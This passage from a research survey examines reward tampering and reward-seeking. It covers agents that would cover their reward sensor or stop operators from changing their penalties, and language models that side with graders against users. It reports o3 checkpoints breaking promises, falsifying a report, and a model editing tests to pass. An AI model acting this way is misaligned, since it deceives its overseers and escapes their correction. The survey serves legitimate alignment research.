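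For the delivery robot, the equivalent test is to cover the sensor and cross the bed. If p is the probability the robot gives to the signal hypothesis, a test returns 5 with probability p and −5 otherwise, compared with a safe 4 on the long route. A successful test gains 1 point on this trip and on every later one, while a failed test loses 9 points once. Over N trips, the test is worth making if

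pN > 9(1 − p)

When p is 10%, the robot should test if it expects to make more than 81 trips. The threshold rises to about nine million trips if p is one in a million.

The argument therefore depends heavily on Assumption 3, which Cohen says fails for a chess program. "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates chess and rewards me when it registers a win", and a program that can only move pieces could hardly test the second idea. The assumption is more plausible for agents that must understand cameras and computers to do their work.

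An interviewer asked whether trainers could hold up the paper themselves and tell the agent that the resulting numbers don't count. Cohen answered that they would need some signal, perhaps a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that its reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. This hypothesis is more complicated, so its initial probability might be lower, and he thinks the approach deserves research. He has also designed an agent that violates assumption 2, but thinks ordinary progress in the field is unlikely to produce one by accident.

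Critics replied that an agent can investigate its reward without seeking it. A video game player studies what raises the score but doesn't want points from cheating. An agent might likewise use what it learns to serve goals it already has. One of the paper's authors acknowledged that the first assumption should have stated more clearly that the agent deliberately models the origin of its reward. But the author added that an agent will behave as the argument predicts, whatever its deeper motive, if it refines its idea of success according to the reward it observes and then pursues success.

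Cohen answered Turner in a similar way on the podcast Hear This Idea. He argued that an agent playing an endless series of unfamiliar games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and that the agent can interfere with any observation. He also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to get it. He thinks "it just wants to win at chess" and "it believes that reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same program, and that this program must have started with a huge bias towards one hypothesis.

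Whether the argument applies depends on how an agent uses the rewards it receives. An agent that treats them as continuing evidence about its goal has a reason to cover the sensor. MuZero doesn't treat rewards this way. It has one reward predictor, assigns no probabilities to rival explanations, and explores by adding random noise to its search rather than by choosing the most informative experiment. A delivery robot that has stopped learning has even less reason to test, because no result could change how it scores a crossing.

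### Scoring the future by today's standard

Designers could also try to remove the reason for tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward function as a program with settings Θ that can change over time. A standard agent, in their sense, maximises the reward it will actually receive:

sum over future times t of R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

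Here Sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and Θₜ stands for the settings at that time. Such an agent may gain by changing the settings. In their alternative, which they trace to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent at time k imagines the same futures but scores all of them with its present settings:

sum over future times t of R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Changing −10 to +10 no longer helps, because the agent scores the resulting crushed flowers at −10.

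Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Each type of object has a value of +1 or −1, and the agent can flip either value by stepping on a certain square. The designers want diamonds, but the initial values reward rocks by mistake. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the values. A standard agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything, so it pursues objects that used to carry a penalty.

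Agents that score the future with their present settings come in two kinds. One kind takes into account that different settings would make it act differently later, so it avoids the user, leaves the squares alone and goes on collecting rocks. The other kind plans as if it would always keep its present settings. It neither seeks nor avoids the correction, so it passes the user while going about its task and then collects diamonds. An operator who wants to retire a penalty should prefer the second kind, because a robot of the first kind that is currently averse to crushing flowers would have a reason to stop the operator from changing the −10. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally behave like the second kind, since its update assumes that the agent will take the best action by its present estimates from the next step on. Some versions of the related method Sarsa may be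 closer to the first.

MuZero seems to be the second kind, because it scores every imagined step with its current reward predictor. But the guarantee requires a reward function that depends on the state of the world and not on its own settings. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent starts with such a function. MuZero has to learn one from the numbers it receives, so using its current predictor protects the flowers only if the predictions depend on what happens to the flowers. If its training data include cases where those numbers changed after someone altered the program, MuZero can learn to predict +10 for a crossing that follows an alteration.

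Everitt and colleagues list two more conditions. The settings must not affect the rest of the world, and for the first kind of agent they must not reveal anything about how the world will behave. Either condition can fail. For instance, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate, or to see how the user reacts.

### Precursors that become bad in themselves

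A predictor can also track something that comes before the penalised event. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward functions that confuse reward, which a state brings by itself, with value, which includes everything expected to follow. Their definition covers any learned reward r̂ that amounts to a mixture

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

with β above 0, apart from a change of scale and an added constant.

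A program that learns a reward function from people's choices can confuse reward with value. For example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, perhaps for her health, and her assistant concludes that she likes the taste. Standard methods show a person two short clips of behaviour and assume that the person prefers the one with more reward in it. If the person also considers what will happen after each clip ends, the program will count those later rewards as part of the reward for the final state. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and clips that each show a single step from the same starting state, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

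A harmless precursor to a penalty can therefore become bad in itself. Suppose the short route begins with a lane, and a person watching clips of the robot dislikes seeing it enter the lane because the flower bed lies ahead. The program learns a reward of −3 for the lane. If the robot could turn off before the bed and make a delivery worth 5, it would score that trip at −3 + 5 = 2 and take the long route, which scores 4. Removing the bed wouldn't help, because the short route would still score only −3 + 6 = 3. In case A, the robot would therefore take the long route, as a robot with an avoidance habit would, even though it planned the trip and correctly predicted that there were no flowers.

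The opposite mistake can make a robot incur the penalty. For example, the learned reward might keep the −10 for crossing the flower bed but also give the robot the value of its position at every step, which is 6 on the far side of the bed and 4 at the midpoint of the long route. After n steps of waiting, the robot will have −10 + 6n on the far side and 4n at the midpoint. If it expects to wait for more than five steps, it gets more reward by driving over the flowers and parking in front of the customer without delivering anything.

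Marklund and colleagues show that a small amount of confusion can be enough to give an agent the worst possible result. In their example, an agent spends a long time in an ordinary state worth 0, passes through a stepping stone worth −1, reaches a goal worth M, and starts again. If the ordinary state lasts 100 steps on average and M is 20, the circuit earns 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward for the stepping stone is +1 instead of −1, staying there appears to earn 1 per step, while the circuit appears to earn only 21/102, or about 0.21. The agent then stays on the stepping stone forever and actually receives −1 per step.

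The damage occurs only when the agent can't reach the goal often and can linger at a stepping stone. Marklund and colleagues proved their results about severe failure only for this example, and they expect real reward functions to fit their definition only loosely. MuZero's reward predictor is also less prone to this problem when its rewards come from a sensor, because it learns from the number received at each step. The risk is greater when a designer adds rewards for progress or when a model of human preferences supplies the rewards.

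### Penalties for being caught

Byrnes's 2025 work is about the reward function itself, in future agents that combine planning with a brain-like version of actor-critic learning. He calls a reward function behaviourist if it judges only what an agent visibly does, as most in use do. To an agent trained with one, a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same as a penalty for getting caught. Undetected lies go unpunished, so continued learning favours the second interpretation, as a faulty sensor would for the delivery robot. Byrnes expects such agents to eventually appear cooperative while they look for chances to misbehave unseen.

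David Silver and Richard Sutton suggested that an agent's reward could combine measurements such as heart rate or exam results, and that user feedback could adjust the combination. Silver has said that a system told to make paperclips would change course once it noticed people's distress. Byrnes objects that every reward function available in this scheme would reward dangerous behaviour, and that an agent could always force people to give good feedback.

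Byrnes looks to human social instincts for an alternative. People can feel bad just from thinking that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away and will never know what the person did. He uses spiders to explain how thoughts might trigger a penalty. An inborn detector can respond to the sight of a large spider, but not to the knowledge that one is nearby. If the penalty came only from seeing the spider, a person could learn to feel better by closing their eyes. He proposes that the brain has a learned component that generalizes from seeing spiders to thinking about them and triggers a real penalty for the thought. For compassion, he suggests that this component learns only when other people are present, so it doesn't learn to disregard their suffering when they are absent.

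A designer might copy the idea by letting the robot's reward predictor learn from crossings only when the sensor is known to be working. The predictor could then keep responding to flowers even after the robot had crossed a bed without being punished. Byrnes warns that an agent that stops updating its motives will also keep any errors in them. For example, a robot that had learned to dislike the lane would go on avoiding it. He also says that no one, including him, yet knows how to write a reward function that would make a very capable agent safe.

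## Planning and reasoning about graders in agents trained by model-free methods

A policy-gradient update makes some actions more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't restrict what the network computes before choosing one. If looking ahead brings more reward, training can strengthen the parts of the network that do it. A model-free learner may therefore learn to plan, and even to reason about the process that trains it.

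### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The clearest examples come from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that learned the game by a model-free actor-critic method. It received +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing and −0.01 for every step. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

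Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its actions accordingly. To look for plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it, if any did. On the network's middle layer, this probe had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions, where 1 means no false alarms or misses. A probe given only the square's contents scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

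The researchers then changed the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it normally took the short one. On squares along the short path, they added the activity pattern that the probe associated with "never going there". At the start of the long path, they added the pattern for moving along it. The agent then took the long path in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer. In another 200 levels, the same method made it push a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of trials. Patterns from untrained probes worked in only 4% to 34%.

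The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct. In some examples, it first planned an obvious route that a wall blocked and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. It also adjusted its plans when walls appeared or disappeared. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the decoded plan matched its later actions more and more closely.

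Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a second network of the same design and read its plans without a probe. The network keeps 96 maps of the board, and 59 of them contain parts of routes. For example, an active square in one of the "right" maps means that a box will leave that square to the right. When the researchers stopped these 59 maps from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 maps.

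The weights connecting the maps extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These weights contain part of a transition model, since they encode where each push would take a box. Walls produce negative numbers in the maps, and the same weights carry these numbers back along a route that has hit a dead end, which erases the route and allows another to form. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The suppression mechanism had formed after 19 million steps, less than 1% of the training. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four other networks trained separately.

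### Where the step penalty went

The negative numbers at the walls mark impossible moves. They are not penalties, because every step in this version of the game lowers the reward by 0.1, whether or not the player walks into a wall. The step penalty does not appear in the maps, where a long route can be as strongly active as a short one. The network usually takes short routes because they need fewer rounds of extension to connect a box to its target.

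Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose badly. They started it with two routes, one 13 steps long and the other 7, each already drawn except for its last two squares. It chose the longer route, which incurred an extra 0.6 in step penalties. When they left three squares out of the long route and two out of the short one, it chose the short one.

This network plans where the boxes will go, but it avoids the step penalty by something closer to habit. It has no prediction of the −0.1 to use when it chooses between routes. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, its critic probably estimates the return by counting active squares. That estimate would reflect the penalty, but the critic doesn't choose the moves. The network can adapt to a new wall because it can see the wall. But if the designers stopped training and then changed the reward to +0.1 for every step, the network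 would still finish levels quickly, because nothing it observes shows the reward.

Finding a planner inside a trained network therefore doesn't show that the planner takes penalties into account. The −1 penalty for pushing a box off a target would be a more revealing test, because the network can observe the push and a good solution may sometimes require it. Researchers could check whether the maps represent such pushes differently from others.

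The network design in both studies suits this kind of planning, because it has a grid-shaped memory and runs several rounds of computation before each move. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain everything the network does, including what makes it switch from one box to another. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

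### What a general agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proves that if an agent can achieve many different goals, its policy contains a model of its environment, however the agent was designed and trained.

The environment must have a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe, and at least two actions. The probabilities of moving between states must stay fixed, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the customer and then returning to the depot, or a choice between several sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Someone who can query the policy can then estimate P, the probability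 that an action in one state leads to another given state, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the limit is about 0.45 for goals with two subgoals and 0.045 for goals with 101. An agent that can handle long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it fails fairly often.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose the delivery robot sometimes gets stuck in a muddy lane. Someone could give it the goal of either getting through at least seven times in ten attempts or getting through fewer than seven times, and have it commit to one option with its first action. The robot's choice shows which result is more likely, and repeating the test with other numbers narrows down the probability of getting through. A robot that reliably chooses well must have this information somewhere in its policy.

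Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every goal concerning the next state and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. They also tested agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

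A world model in this sense consists only of transition probabilities. The theorem's environment has no reward function, and whoever sets the goal decides what counts as success. A robot could therefore know exactly which route crosses the flower bed without predicting the −10 penalty. Its model would have to cover the penalty only if the penalty were part of the state, such as a number on a display the robot could see, and the robot could handle goals involving that number.

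Richens and colleagues also note that their proof shows the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem doesn't cover the original delivery robot anyway, because the robot has only one job. If crushed flowers stay crushed and nobody replants the bed, the robot's environment doesn't qualify either, because it can't return to its earlier state.

### Language models that know about graders

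Language models learn about reward because they first learn to predict text, some of which describes reinforcement learning, graders and the companies that use them. Developers then train the models further with policy-gradient methods such as GRPO. Because the models already represent reward, this training could strengthen that representation's influence on what they do, as Turner has conceded.

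*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Some models write out this reasoning. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model (a copy saved near the end of training) decided to disregard the user and satisfy the grader.

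However, written reasoning is an incomplete guide to whether a model is taking its grader into account. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite two findings by Anthropic. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

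Researchers can tell a model in the prompt what its grader wants and see whether it complies, but this test is also unreliable because capable models may recognise it. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it expected graders to reward that choice.

### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by changing what the model believes before the test begins. They continue its training on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat some claim as established fact, a technique called synthetic document finetuning. They do this with two copies of the same model. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers, say, single quotation marks in computer code and another party that prefers double ones. For the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then do the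 same tasks, and the researchers calculate

gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of single quotes when the other party prefers them)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how AI models respond, so a copy can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

The documents include a second party because, in early trials where they described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that whoever they wanted to please shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would support compliance, and adopted the style.

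To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurements mostly identified the party each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of coding tasks.

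They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the gap between how often the checkpoints sided with each changed much less over the run. If the later checkpoints had only been better at absorbing documents, these gaps should have grown as well.

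The researchers also tested honesty, where the stakes are higher than with quotation marks. They gave the model a programming task that it could finish only with a restricted editing tool. A supervisor would grant the necessary access only if the model promised never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands finishing the task by any means. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

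| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Compared with the other set of documents, the set about a grader that rewards finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 for the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a regulatory report.

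The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as after seeing the first set, so almost all of the difference came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. This would make sense if the model had already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. The result also means that reward-seeking made the model more honest in that condition, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, possibly because they drew attention to honesty in general.

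Training that rewards cheating seems to increase the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks, and it learned to pass them by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared this version with the original model on a choice between two ways of building lists in Python. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5 gave 2 and 15 points. None of the documents mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training had apparently taught them something more general than how to edit tests.

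Højmark and colleagues caution that the increase over training comes from a single run of one family of models, and that most of the tasks were short programming exercises. They had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times to get reliable results, so if another model showed no gap, the cause might be a poor setup rather than a lack of reward-seeking. Finetuned copies did not always recall the implanted facts when they were relevant. The documents about one party may have been more convincing than those about another, although this can't explain why the gap grew between checkpoints that received the same documents. The finetuning may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not check, and more capable models may notice that someone has tampered with their beliefs.

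Each result also comes from a single finetuned copy per condition. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, with partly different documents, the rates varied by 4 to 6 points. This variation is small compared with the 78-point difference for the late checkpoint, but not compared with the 16-point difference for the early one.

### The documents as a revaluation test

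This procedure is close to a revaluation test in which each copy learns an action's consequences from documents. Unlike a Q-learner, a language model can learn from documents, even though its reinforcement learning was model-free.

An avoidance habit would not depend on what the documents described, so habit can't fully explain the late checkpoint's behaviour in this task. A model that disliked unfinished tasks or broken promises for their own sake would also have behaved much the same in both conditions. The results therefore suggest that the model was motivated by the verdict it expected from the grader, which is the equivalent of caring about the signal rather than the event. However, the model may instead have treated the grader's preference as the best evidence of what its developers really wanted, despite the documents about the leadership.

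The large positive gaps are evidence against the models pursuing penalties, because a model that did so would have gone against the grader and produced a negative gap. But a negative gap would not have proved that a model was pursuing penalties, since a model that simply obeyed OpenAI's leadership would also have produced one.

The documents change which action the model expects the grader to reward, not how much the grader's approval matters to it, so in Dickinson and Balleine's terms they test belief more than desire. Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish terminal reward-seeking, where a model seeks approval for its own sake, from instrumental reward-seeking, where it seeks approval for some further purpose such as avoiding retraining. Both kinds of model would change their behaviour in the same way.

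Further documents might distinguish these two motives. Both copies could learn from them that the grader still scores every answer but that nobody uses the scores to train or select models any more. A model that sought approval to avoid retraining would lose its reason to please the grader, while one that valued the score itself would keep trying to. But a model might also keep trying because it didn't believe the documents, so the researchers would have to check separately whether it believed them.

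### Separating penalties from missed rewards

The results also don't show whether the model was seeking approval or avoiding penalties. Højmark and colleagues described the grader and the other parties in neutral or positive terms to keep the comparison fair, so they did not vary penalties separately from rewards. The difference would not affect GRPO's updates, but a model trained on human writing might still respond differently to a fine and a missed bonus.

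Researchers could test this by implanting beliefs about specific scores and comparing three graders in the promise task. The first gives +1 for keeping the promise and 0 for breaking it. The second gives 0 for keeping it and −1 for breaking it. The third gives 0 for keeping it, and −1 for breaking it followed by +3 for the finished task. The table shows what each motive would favour.

| What the model wants | +1 for keeping, 0 for breaking | 0 for keeping, −1 for breaking | 0 for keeping, −1 + 3 for breaking |
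|---|---|---|---|
| The highest total score | Keep | Keep | Break |
| No penalties at all | No preference | Keep | Keep |
| To receive penalties | No preference | Break | Break |

Where the table has "no preference", the model's other values or habits would determine what it does. The third grader distinguishes a model that avoids all penalties from one that maximises its score, and the second distinguishes both of these from a model that pursues penalties.

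As in the original study, each grader would need an opposing party and a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped. Words like "punish" might affect the model regardless of the scores, so some documents should give only the numbers. With about 300 attempts per condition, as in the promise task, the margin of error for the difference between two rates near 50% is about 8 points. Separately finetuned copies can differ by several more points, so the researchers would need several copies per condition to detect a modest effect.

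They should also find out what the model knows about its own training. If it knows how GRPO works, it may treat the first two graders as equivalent. Equal results for those two graders would then show little about how the model would respond to a penalty it believed was real.
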